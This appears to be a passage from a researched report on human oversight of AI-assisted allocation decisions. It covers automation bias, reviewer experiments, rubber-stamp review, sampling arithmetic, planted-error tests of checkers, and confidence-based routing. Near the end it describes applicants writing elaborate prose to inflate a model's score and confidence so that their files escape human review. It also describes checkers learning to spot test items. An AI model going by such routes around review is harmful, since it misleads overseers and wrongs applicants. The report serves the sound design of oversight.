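Having a person review disputed files, or approve every decision, helps only if that person can tell which decision is right. The reviewer usually sees the model's recommendation before deciding, and this can change their judgment. Some reviewers accept wrong advice and others reject good advice, sometimes in the same experiment.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

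Early evidence on automation bias came from aviation. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 study in which pilots received instructions from an automated checklist to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Three-quarters of the pilots did so, although their instruments contradicted the instructions. With a traditional checklist, only a quarter made that mistake.

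Automation bias also includes failing to act because the system raised no alarm. A benefits officer who overlooks an obviously forged payslip because the system didn't flag it makes this kind of mistake, called an error of omission. Stopping a payment because of a false fraud alert is an error of commission.

Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias, where people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where they look at it and follow the machine anyway. More time and easier access to the documents might help an officer who never opened the payslip, but probably not one who read it and still trusted the score.

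In 2019 Ben Green, whose later critique of oversight policies is discussed above, and Yiling Chen tested how people use risk scores. In their first experiment, reported in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, estimated the risk that criminal defendants posed. Even when they saw the algorithm's score, the workers predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they could not tell how accurate either they or the algorithm were. When the defendant was Black, they were 36% more likely to estimate a higher risk than the algorithm did and 22% less likely to estimate a lower one.

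A second experiment, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), added loan decisions and tried several ways of presenting the score. Some improved predictions, but participants still judged accuracy poorly and showed bias. The participants were not judges or loan officers, so the experiments are better evidence about untrained people than about professionals.

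Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for a related problem called selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants in the Netherlands saw a prediction about a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They followed the two about equally, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in an experiment with 904 people, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference to this effect.

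When the same researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. They ran the repeat shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert. The evidence that officials in particular follow advice selectively is therefore mixed.

### Three experiments with professionals

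A European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In Italy and Germany, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

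About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic and fair AIs equally, but not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This was still enough to change who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when working alone, neither sex when using the fair AI, and men when using the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

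Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Those who had an AI followed it so loosely that they earned no more than those who worked alone. They took on some of the generic AI's bias and got little benefit from its accuracy. This may be partly because the experiment paid for performance and not for fairness. In later interviews, 13 participants put their company's interests above their own views of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override.

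The second experiment used errors that should have been easy to spot. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

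When the suggestion was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.59 points if it came from an AI. After statistical adjustments, the difference was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the source made no significant difference. It is worrying if a fund's reviewers miss unduly harsh scores, because these can lead to undeserved refusals.

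The remaining error is larger than the 22%, although the 22% gets the most attention. Teachers who believed a colleague had set the harsh mark still ended up 1.39 points off, compared with 3 points if they had left it unchanged. No group graded without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of this error came from the suggestion and how much from teachers' ordinary differences in marking.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference mainly to teachers seeing the AI as competent. This explanation is doubtful because the teachers gave their opinions of the grader after marking the work, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the human in both scenarios. The extra deference appeared among younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers, but some of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

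The third experiment, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), took place during a selective American university's actual 2022 admissions round, which had 19,545 applications. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy that scored each applicant from 1 to 10, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. Among these, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

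This is good news for applicants who happened to get the worse score, but Lee and colleagues can only rule out an effect larger than about one percentage point, and a smaller effect could still matter to these applicants. About 4% of the applicants in this group got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of one percentage point would have improved their chances by roughly a quarter.

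The experiment also did not test whether officers catch errors, because neither score was known to be wrong. Officers may have discounted small differences between scores, or paid little attention to the scores at all. In the second case, the officers would be independent of the model, but the university would have gained little from using it.

### Reviewers who corrected the model

The most encouraging evidence comes from child-welfare hotlines in the United States, where staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues summarise two studies. In one, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the risk score on their screen was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

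In the other, Cheng and colleagues studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff sent Black and white children's cases for investigation at rates that differed by 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. The smaller gap shows that people can counteract a pattern in a model's recommendations, though it does not prove that individual decisions were more accurate.

Discretion can also make a disparity worse. When Kentucky introduced default bail decisions based on risk scores, judges overrode the default to impose harsher conditions more often on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants. A benefits office with the same problem could produce unequal results even if its model were unbiased, so it should audit the overrides as well as the model's scores.

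### Why the results differ

The most useful difference between these cases is whether the reviewer has information the model lacks. Hotline staff can hear details from a caller that the score leaves out. Admissions officers read recommendation letters that neither model was given. But the hiring and banking professionals had exactly the same facts about each applicant as the AI. When they departed from its advice, they could only be weighing those facts differently, and the AI had learned its weights from the applicants' actual results.

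In an experiment with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated their own evidence and the AI's as independent when the two overlapped. A grant reviewer could make the same mistake by reading a glowing reference and then taking a high score from the model as confirmation, although the model's score drew on the same letter.

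Expertise helps less than one might expect. The teachers who missed part of an obvious error averaged almost 20 years of experience. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong advice from a computer made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists followed the advice more often, but experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss a problem when the system gave no alert. Experience may teach people that the system is usually right, which gives them less reason to check it.

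How the institution presents the score probably matters too. The university described its score as a rough guide to where officers should focus, and it rejected nobody on the score alone. The teachers, by contrast, saw a finished mark that they could leave in place. Jovchevski and colleagues report that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports the person's analysis. None of the experiments with professionals varied only the presentation, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

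Having to justify a disagreement could also discourage overrides, since agreeing takes no effort. But the hotline staff needed a supervisor's approval and still rejected many bad scores. They had strong reason to, because a child's safety was at stake and they had information to show the supervisor. A clerk who only senses that a grant score is too low is in a weaker position.

### Review in name only

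These skills only help if the reviewer opens the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and the doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process sped up payment for routine treatments.

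At 1.2 seconds each, one person could review the example fund's 20,000 applications in under seven hours, and the fund could truthfully say that a human had approved every decision. A person cannot read a medical record or a grant application in that time, so the software makes the decision in practice. A fund can detect this from its own records by checking how long reviewers keep each file open and whether they open the supporting documents. These checks are better evidence of neglect than of careful review, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

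When staff have only seconds to approve a recommendation, Jovchevski and colleagues regard the problem as wrongful use of the system. They reserve the term "automation bias" for people who had contrary evidence available and a realistic chance to use it, so blaming automation bias in such a case would be misleading. In an allocation office, this means the managers who set the quota are responsible, and training the reviewers to be more sceptical will not help.

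### When the model is better than the reviewer

A conscientious reviewer can still do harm by overruling a model that was right. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions, but also overturns a share *f* of the right ones. If all errors are equally bad, review reduces the number of errors only when

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The table applies this to 20,000 decisions. The reviewer corrects 70% of the wrong decisions and overturns 5% of the right ones.

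| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 280 | 980 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 900 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 4,000 | 2,800 | 800 | 2,000 |

The reviewer halves the errors of the worst model but nearly triples those of the example fund's model, which is wrong 2% of the time. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 6.7% of cases. A fund that improves its model should therefore check whether its reviewers still help.

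The 5% may also be too low. The NeurIPS experiments showed that people disagree widely about quality, so a reviewer who is free to override research funding decisions could reverse many more.

Some evidence suggests that people also intervene in the wrong cases. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

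A fund can get more from the same reviewer by choosing which files they check. As in the earlier calculation, a reviewer of the example fund's 2,000 awards would stop 140 undeserved ones and cancel 90 deserved ones. Only 200 of the 18,000 refusals are wrong, so a reviewer of those would approve 140 people who were wrongly refused, but also 890 who did not qualify. Two models disagree on 480 applications, and the first model is wrong on about 240 of them. A reviewer of these 480 would correct 168 errors and introduce 12. The real figures would probably be worse, because cases on which the models disagree may be hard for people too.

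These counts give equal weight to undeserved refusals and undeserved awards. If the money pays for food or rent, a fund might accept several undeserved awards to prevent one undeserved refusal. It should make that choice openly and adjust the cut-off or the budget, because generosity that depends on individual reviewers' overrides is unpredictable.

An override can lower measured accuracy without being a mistake. In Virginia, according to Lee and colleagues, judges used risk scores in sentencing but were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves a second chance even when the score predicts future crime. An institution has to decide which reasons of this kind its rules allow before it can tell whether reviewers improve its decisions.

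Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in an earlier version of the radiology paper, concluded that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to a person or to the AI, rather than to a person with the AI's help. At the example fund, the model would then decide clear cases alone, and people would decide the rest without seeing its score. If the model wrongly classified an applicant's case as clear, no person would review it unless she appealed or the fund happened to check her file. In Europe, some of these automatic decisions might also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

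### Designing the reviewer's task

Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the model's is one of the few designs that Green accepts can help. Reviewers then don't start from the model's score, and the fund has a record of how often they change a decision after seeing it. They may still combine the two opinions badly, as the radiologists did, but the fund could avoid that with a fixed rule, such as sending every disagreement of more than two points to a second person. The main drawback is that reviews take longer, because reviewers must read the whole file to form an independent view.

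If this is too expensive, the fund can show reviewers evidence instead of a verdict. The screen could state the household's income and link to the payslip, but leave out the recommendation to refuse. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) gives another reason to avoid ready-made answers. In Spatola's own research, systems that gave direct answers were associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on them were later worse at noticing even obvious errors. Reviewers may therefore catch more errors in a short trial of a new system than they will after six months.

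Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction through "reflection machines", which prompt people to think about a recommendation, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt it. A defeater for a benefit refusal might be that the model did not account for a recent job loss. Too many prompts would slow reviewers down and could lead them to click through without reading, so a fund should test whether the prompts lead to more correct decisions or only to more overrides.

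Warnings are easier to provide but less useful. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had information about possible errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 82% of those who did not have it. But knowing that a system makes errors is easier than finding the error in a particular file. Participants who had accepted more of the AI's biased advice also tended to rate it as more helpful, so reviewers' satisfaction is weak evidence of how well they review.

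Workload affects automation bias, but a fund can't determine from that alone how many files a reviewer can safely handle in a day. It can at least calculate how much time its quota allows for each file. A reviewer with six hours for reading can spend 20 minutes on each file if the quota is 18, but only 72 seconds if it is 300. A sensible way to set the limit is to give reviewers different workloads in a trial and see at what point they start missing more errors.

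Authority to overrule the model is just as important, but it needs limits because reviewers can act on their own prejudices. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when and how to override, and data on their performance and possible biases. A fund could allow a reviewer to override a score only by naming a fact that the model missed or misread, or a rule that it misapplied. For example, a reviewer could object that the model counted a one-off insurance payment as regular income, but not merely that an applicant seems more deserving. This rule would be too strict for grants that depend on judgments of quality, where a second reviewer might be a better check.

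If reviewers must explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model is less work. The fund can reduce this incentive by having reviewers name the document that settled each case, whether or not they agree with the model. At one minute per file, this would take about 330 hours for all 20,000 applications, or 33 hours for the 2,000 proposed awards.

The best-supported design gives reviewers access to facts the model lacks. Lee and colleagues cite a trial at Georgia State University in which advisers worked with an algorithm that identified students who might need help. About two-thirds of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. A reviewer at a fund could call the applicant, check a tax record or ask a local partner whether a project exists.

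But the additional information should be relevant to the rules. The professionals in the European Commission's study believed they were better than an AI at judging applicants' "soft" qualities, but those qualities are hard for anyone else to check. In an unstructured conversation, a reviewer may learn more about an applicant's accent and confidence than about her income.

### Does proper review use up the time saved?

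All these measures take time, and saving time is often the reason for buying the model. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that this conflict is unavoidable for general-purpose AI. They write about policing but expect the same problem in other public services.

Relins and Birks contrast general-purpose models with older, narrow tools. A narrow tool does one measurable task, such as estimating a risk, and has a known error rate. The official decides whether the result makes sense given what else she knows, without redoing the calculation. A general-purpose model can instead write the whole analysis that the official used to write. To find an error in it, she must already know the right analysis or work it out herself, which makes the model's work redundant. They conclude that such a tool saves as much time as promised only if people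 relax their oversight.

In the example fund, reading a file and deciding takes 20 minutes. If a reviewer has to do all of that and then spend two minutes reading the model's report, using the model raises the total time for 20,000 applications from about 6,700 hours to 7,300. If the reviewer only has to check the report, and that takes five minutes, the total falls to about 1,700 hours. The argument therefore depends on whether a person can check an answer much faster than she could produce it, and Relins and Birks offer no measurements of this.

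A reviewer can easily check some of the model's answers. If the model reports that a household earned $14,300 and cites the page, she can confirm the figure in seconds. Omissions are much harder to catch. If a summary leaves out a letter on page 40, the reviewer has no reason to turn to that page, and she can rule out such an omission only by reading everything. A fund can reduce the problem by listing the facts that every case must contain, because an empty field is easy to see, but it cannot list every unusual circumstance that might matter.

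One could object that managers review their staff's reports every day without redoing the work. Relins and Birks partly answer this by arguing that a colleague's reasoning is some guide to the quality of the conclusion, while a language model can write a persuasive justification for a wrong conclusion. But managers also rely on a colleague's record, and a fund can build a similar record for a model by having people decide a sample of cases in full and counting how often the model was wrong. The time this takes depends mainly on the sample's size, so the fund can still save time on the remaining cases.

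Relins and Birks doubt that such a record is possible when there is no agreed standard for a correct answer. Their objection is weak for an income limit, where they would prefer a narrow tool anyway if one is feasible. It is stronger for a judgment about which community project deserves money. But in that case, even a full human review cannot show that the model was wrong, only that another reader would have chosen differently.

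The argument also assumes that the purpose of using a model is to save time. A fund might instead have its reviewers read every file as before and use the model to point out things they missed. This would cost more than human review alone, and the fund would have to show that the better decisions were worth the money.

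## How many decisions to check, and how to test the checkers

A record of a model's mistakes is only as reliable as the sample of cases behind it and the people who checked them. Both can be tested, and most of the arithmetic is simple. The calculations below assume a reviewer needs 20 minutes per file and catches 60% of the model's mistakes, rather than the 70% used earlier.

### What 1,000 random files reveal

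Suppose the example fund picks 1,000 of its 20,000 files at random. Reading them takes about 333 hours. The sample is a twentieth of the files, so on average it contains 20 of the 400 wrong decisions, and the reviewers find 12 of them.

If the fund reports 12 errors in 1,000, it understates its error rate by 40%. It has to divide the 12 by the catch rate of 60%, which gives 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Because samples vary by chance, finding 12 errors is compatible with about 200 to 700 wrong decisions in all, even if the fund knows the catch rate exactly.

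Reviewers also object to decisions that were right. If they do so 5% of the time, as in the earlier examples, they raise 49 false objections along with the 12 true ones, and the apparent error rate is 6.1%. In principle the fund can correct for this. If *q* is the share of decisions reviewers object to, *c* the catch rate and *f* the rate of false objections, the true error rate is

(*q* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

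With these figures, the estimate is (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) = 2%. If the fund believed *f* was 4% instead of 5%, its estimate would be 3.8%, nearly double. When errors are rare, it is safer to have a second person settle the 61 objections, which takes about 20 hours.

A single rate can also hide the errors that matter. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026), a study of how public bodies check what AI produces, describes a British testing framework with an illustrative pass mark, under which reviewers must find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. In the example fund, a model that refused every applicant would pass, because 90% of its decisions would be acceptable.

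The American food-assistance programme SNAP reports one error rate for the sums households receive and another, the "negative error rate", for decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists state targets of at most 6% for payment errors and 1% for negative errors. The example fund would also need separate rates, because one in ten of its awards is wrong but only one in ninety of its refusals.

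### Looking for ten cheats

Random checks are poor at finding rare problems. Suppose ten manipulated applications have won awards. If each has a 5% chance of being sampled, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing the manipulation in a sampled application, the fund has a 3% chance of catching any given one. Its chance of catching at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

The fund is much more likely to catch cheats in the same 333 hours if it draws all 1,000 files from the 2,000 awards. The chance of catching each cheat rises to 30% (0.5 × 0.6), and the chance of catching at least one of the ten rises to about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The reviewers would also find about 60 of the 200 undeserved awards, worth $300,000. But they would not check any refusals, so the 200 people whom the model wrongly refused would still get nothing.

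A compromise is to read 500 awards and 500 refusals. Reviewers would still have about an 80% chance of catching at least one cheat. They would find only three or four wrongful refusals, because these are so rare, but the fund would at least learn if refusals were going badly wrong.

The 97% figure holds only if the reviewers notice each cheat independently. If all ten applicants copied one trick from the same website, the reviewers might recognise it every time or never. If there is a 60% chance that they recognise it, the chance of catching anyone falls to about 60%, and checking more files hardly helps. The figure also depends on reviewers noticing manipulation as often as ordinary mistakes, which the fund would have to test. On average, the check itself catches only three of the ten cheats, so catching one is valuable mainly because the fund can then search all the other files for the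 same trick.

### When a clean sample is reassuring

Auditors sometimes want to know how many files they must read without finding an error before calling a system safe. If 1% of decisions are wrong, the chance that *n* random files contain no error is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So 299 clean files rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Reading them takes about 100 hours.

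That calculation assumes reviewers catch every error. If they approve files without reading them, every sample will look clean, whatever the error rate. If they catch 60% of errors and 1% of files contain one, they will find errors in only 0.6% of files, and the chance that 299 files all look clean is 17%, not 5%. The fund would need 498 clean files to rule out a 1% error rate. With 299, it can only rule out rates above about 1.7%.

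The result also applies only to the group the fund sampled from. An overall error rate of 1% would mean 200 wrong decisions, and if all of them were awards, one award in ten would be wrong. To show that few awards are wrong, the fund has to sample them separately.

### How large a penalty would deter cheating

Checks can also discourage people from cheating in the first place. An undetected cheat gains $5,000. A detected one loses the award and pays a penalty *F*. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating stops paying on average when

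*F* = $5,000 × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

| Files checked | Hours | Chance of catching a given cheat | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of all 20,000 | 333 | 3% | about $162,000 |
| 1,000 of the 2,000 awards | 333 | 30% | about $11,700 |
| All 2,000 awards | 667 | 60% | about $3,300 |

The formula assumes an applicant who cares only about the average gain, knows the chance of detection, has a trick that always works and costs nothing, and would win nothing honestly. Someone with a 10% chance of winning honestly has more to lose by cheating, so the first two penalties fall to $145,000 and $10,000. It would take a penalty of $495,000 to deter an applicant who believes the chance of detection is 1%. A fund that checks half its awards should therefore say so, without revealing which half.

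Few funds could collect $162,000 from somebody who applied for $5,000. A more realistic penalty is a ban from future rounds. If an honest applicant has a 10% chance of winning $5,000 each year, a ten-year ban costs about $5,000, which deters cheating only if the fund catches at least half of all cheaters. If each check has a 60% chance of catching a cheater, the fund would have to check 83% of its awards. Deterrence therefore has to come mostly from checking winners, because the fund can't impose penalties severe enough to make up for rare checks.

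### Planting errors to test the reviewers

All these figures depend on the catch rate. A fund cannot learn this rate from ordinary work, because nobody records the errors that reviewers miss. It can measure the rate by mixing in planted errors, decisions it knows to be wrong, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 72%. If they find 120 of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. Fifty planted files add only 17 hours of reading, but they can test only the team as a whole. Each of ten reviewers would see five planted errors, and one who found three could have a true catch rate anywhere between 15% and 95%.

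In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose judging reviewers at AI companies by the share of deliberately seeded flaws they miss. They point to baggage screening and clinical laboratories in the United States, where such tests have been used for years.

Airport security is the best documented case of testing checkers. Software inserts stored X-ray pictures of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags and records whether the officer notices them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that officers at one European airport found 88% of these planted threats, and that earlier studies elsewhere found detection rates between 80% and 90%. Under EU rules, officers at many airports whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before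 they return to screening.

Planted images also keep officers alert, because people notice fewer threats when threats are rare, and give them regular feedback, which they almost never get from real bombs. A fund that planted errors would get the same benefits, but the added alertness would complicate the measurement. Adding 50 planted errors to a sample that contains 20 real ones raises the share of wrong decisions from 2% to nearly 7%, and reviewers may then catch a larger share of errors than they do in a normal week.

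Officers can also learn to spot the test. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, the screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic in some way. Some threats passed through the heel of a shoe, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners found fault with 65% of the images in which the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those in which it was in a bag. An officer who learns to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding bombs. A benefits office could make the same mistake by planting payslips that all have the same typeface.

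Planted errors must also be as hard to find as the model's real ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested this with face recognition. They collected pairs of photographs of different people whom four commercial algorithms would have wrongly matched, then asked 801 untrained volunteers whether each pair showed the same person. The volunteers missed 8.5% of the mistakes that the algorithms make on loose settings and 21% of those they still make on much stricter settings. Stricter settings produce fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones involve people who look alike.

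The same thing could happen when a fund buys a better model. The new model no longer makes the easy errors, so reviewers catch a smaller share of the rest, and a test that uses planted errors from the old model overstates their catch rate. If reviewers find 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, a fund that finds 12 errors in its random sample will estimate a total of 300 wrong decisions when the right estimate is 600. Edakoth and colleagues also found that the share of errors missed at the strictest settings varied nearly twofold between algorithms of similar accuracy. A fund therefore has to repeat the test with each new model.

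The volunteers' caution also made them miss true matches. They recognised only 67% of the pairs that showed the same person. Three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged them to doubt every match. A fund should therefore plant correct decisions as well as wrong ones, or reviewers could pass the test by objecting to everything.

The best source of realistic planted errors is the model's own past mistakes, which the fund can copy into files with invented names so that no real applicant receives a wrong decision. But the fund only knows about mistakes that somebody noticed, and these are probably the easier ones to spot. It can partly correct for this by including errors that were found without a reviewer's help, for example when an applicant produced a tax record.

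Checkers can also be tested without planted errors, by having two reviewers read the same files. In SNAP, states review about 50,000 household cases a year and the US Department of Agriculture then reviews about half of those again, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. If two reviewers work independently, the number of errors they both find can be used to estimate how many they both missed. Suppose each finds 12 errors in the same 1,000 files, and seven are the same. The second reviewer has found seven of the first one's 12, or 58%, so the second reviewer's own 12 are probably about 58% of all the errors in the sample, which makes the total about 21. If both tend to miss the same difficult errors, the overlap will be larger and the estimate too low. An overlap of ten, for example, would give a total of only about 14. The estimate is also unreliable if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdicts.

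### Random, risk-based and confidence-based checks

Only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but reviewers then spend most of their time on files with nothing wrong. Risk-based selection picks files where errors are more likely or more serious, such as awards, cases near the cut-off, or those where two models disagree. Applicants can also select some cases by challenging a result. In confidence-based selection, people read the cases where the model gives its own answer a low probability.

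Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, measured how well a model's confidence identifies its errors. They used Jev, one of the decision models described earlier, to choose the better of two answers, and passed the case to the much more expensive GPT-6 Astra whenever Jev's confidence was below 90%. In a test on 1,610 new pairs, they passed on 31% of the cases, and these included 85% of Jev's errors. The two models together were right 93.4% of the time, against 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

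The table applies these shares to the example fund. The first three rows use the fund's own figures. The last row is only an illustration, because Jev was wrong far more often than the fund's model and passed its uncertain cases to another model instead of to people.

| Files read | Number | Hours | Wrong decisions among them | Found at a 60% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 | 333 | 20 | 12 |
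| Random awards | 1,000 | 333 | 100 | 60 |
| Two models disagree | 480 | 160 | 240 | 144 |
| Model is unsure | 6,300 | 2,100 | 340 | 204 |

Reading the unsure cases finds the most errors in total. Per hour, it finds nearly three times as many as random reading, but fewer than reading awards or disagreements. The reviewers would also object to about 300 correct decisions among the 6,300, more than the 204 errors they find, so without a second opinion the check would make the results worse.

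A model's confidence scores also depend on technical details. Yorke had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions from the British Parliament into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples. Each setup agreed with human coders between 68% and 70% of the time. Yorke then flagged every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 for human review. This same rule flagged 41% of answers in one setup and 0.9% in another. At the example fund, people would have to review 8,200 files at the first rate and 180 at the second.

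In the standard setup, the rule flagged 36% of the answers, and by calculation these included about two-thirds of those that differed from the human coding. In the setup that flagged 0.9%, the model reasoned in writing before answering, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the rest. The software may have read the score at a point in the text before the final answer, so this does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But a public body could easily make the same mistake and still truthfully say in its policy that people review uncertain cases. Yorke did not test what reviewers would have done with the flagged answers.

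The threshold needs testing on the fund's own cases. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds on about 100 cases with known answers and kept the cheapest one that lost no more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with sending everything to GPT-6. With so few cases, a threshold can pass by luck, so they also tried a stricter rule, which required a pessimistic estimate of the loss (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval) to stay within two points. This cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. On two new and harder sets of questions, the stricter rule matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly but sent 74% of the cases to it.

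A fund with a good model would need far more than 100 cases. At an error rate of 2%, 100 cases contain about two errors, which is too few to show where on the confidence scale errors occur. To see 50 errors, the fund would need about 2,500 carefully decided cases, or it could add known errors from earlier rounds.

### Why confident errors escape

The model's confidence is based on the same reading of the file as its verdict. If it misreads a table and puts the applicant's income far above the limit, nothing in that reading would lower its confidence. Confidence can therefore reveal errors in difficult cases, but not errors caused by information the model misunderstood or missed.

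The number of such errors depends heavily on the model. In two tests by Li and colleagues, 21% and 12% of Jev's errors had a confidence of at least 90%, compared with 41% and 25% for GPT-6 and 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. At these rates, about 50 to 85 of the example fund's 400 errors would skip review with Jev, and about 210 to 270 with Gemini.

Elaborate writing can make a model confident in a wrong judgment. Among the cases where Jev was confident, it was wrong in 7.9% when the worse of two answers was the more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the worse answer was the plainer one. When Jev judged free prose with no reference text to check it against, its confidence averaged 91%, but its accuracy was close to chance and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Many grant applications are free prose with no reference text. An applicant who writes to please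 the model may therefore raise both the score and the model's confidence in it, so that the applications most in need of human review do not get it.

A second model does not reliably solve this. In the experiments by Rao and Callison-Burch described earlier, other models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors, and using each supplier's more expensive model barely improved the result. Agreement is not a reliable check either. In Yorke's study, all eight setups gave the same answer to 908 questions, and for 191 of these it differed from the human coders' answer. The human coders may have been wrong about some of the 191, but a rule that sent people only the questions on which the setups disagreed would have left all of them unchecked.

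The fund therefore has to read a random sample of the files on which its models are confident and agree. In the example, it could read the 480 files on which its two models disagree, 500 of the roughly 1,760 awards and 500 of the roughly 17,760 refusals on which they agree, and 50 files with planted errors. This would take 510 hours and find nearly 160 real errors, compared with about 18 if the reviewers spent the same time on random files. If the ten cheats had fooled both models, the reviewers would have about an 85% chance of catching at least one.

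Almost all the corrections come from the 480 disputed files. The other two samples would yield about 14 corrections, but the fund needs these samples to estimate how many errors the models share. It has to weight the results, because each refusal in the sample represents about 36 others and each award represents between three and four. If checkers found one wrongful refusal among the 500, the fund would estimate about 36 in the whole group, or 60 after allowing for the catch rate, although an estimate from a single case is very rough.

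### Letting a machine queue people but never refuse them

Some institutions have a stricter rule, under which software may approve, sort or prioritise, but only a person may refuse. In *AllotNet*, a model for dividing humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) writes that the system builds a queue for human review and "may not reject anyone on its own".

Canada's immigration department (IRCC) has worked this way for years. In January 2022, it announced that software would sort all temporary visa applications from abroad but would never refuse one or recommend refusing it (IRCC, 2022). That October, it described a tool for visitor records, which let people extend a stay (IRCC, 2022). The tool can automatically approve a routine applicant's eligibility, but an officer still decides whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision.

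The rule treats an undeserved refusal as worse than an undeserved approval, so it sends every refusal, confident or not, to a person. This takes a lot of staff time when most applicants fail. The example fund refuses 18,000 people, and reading their files would take 6,000 hours, only a tenth less than reading every file. The rule is much better suited to a benefit that most applicants deserve than to a grant that nine in ten will not get.

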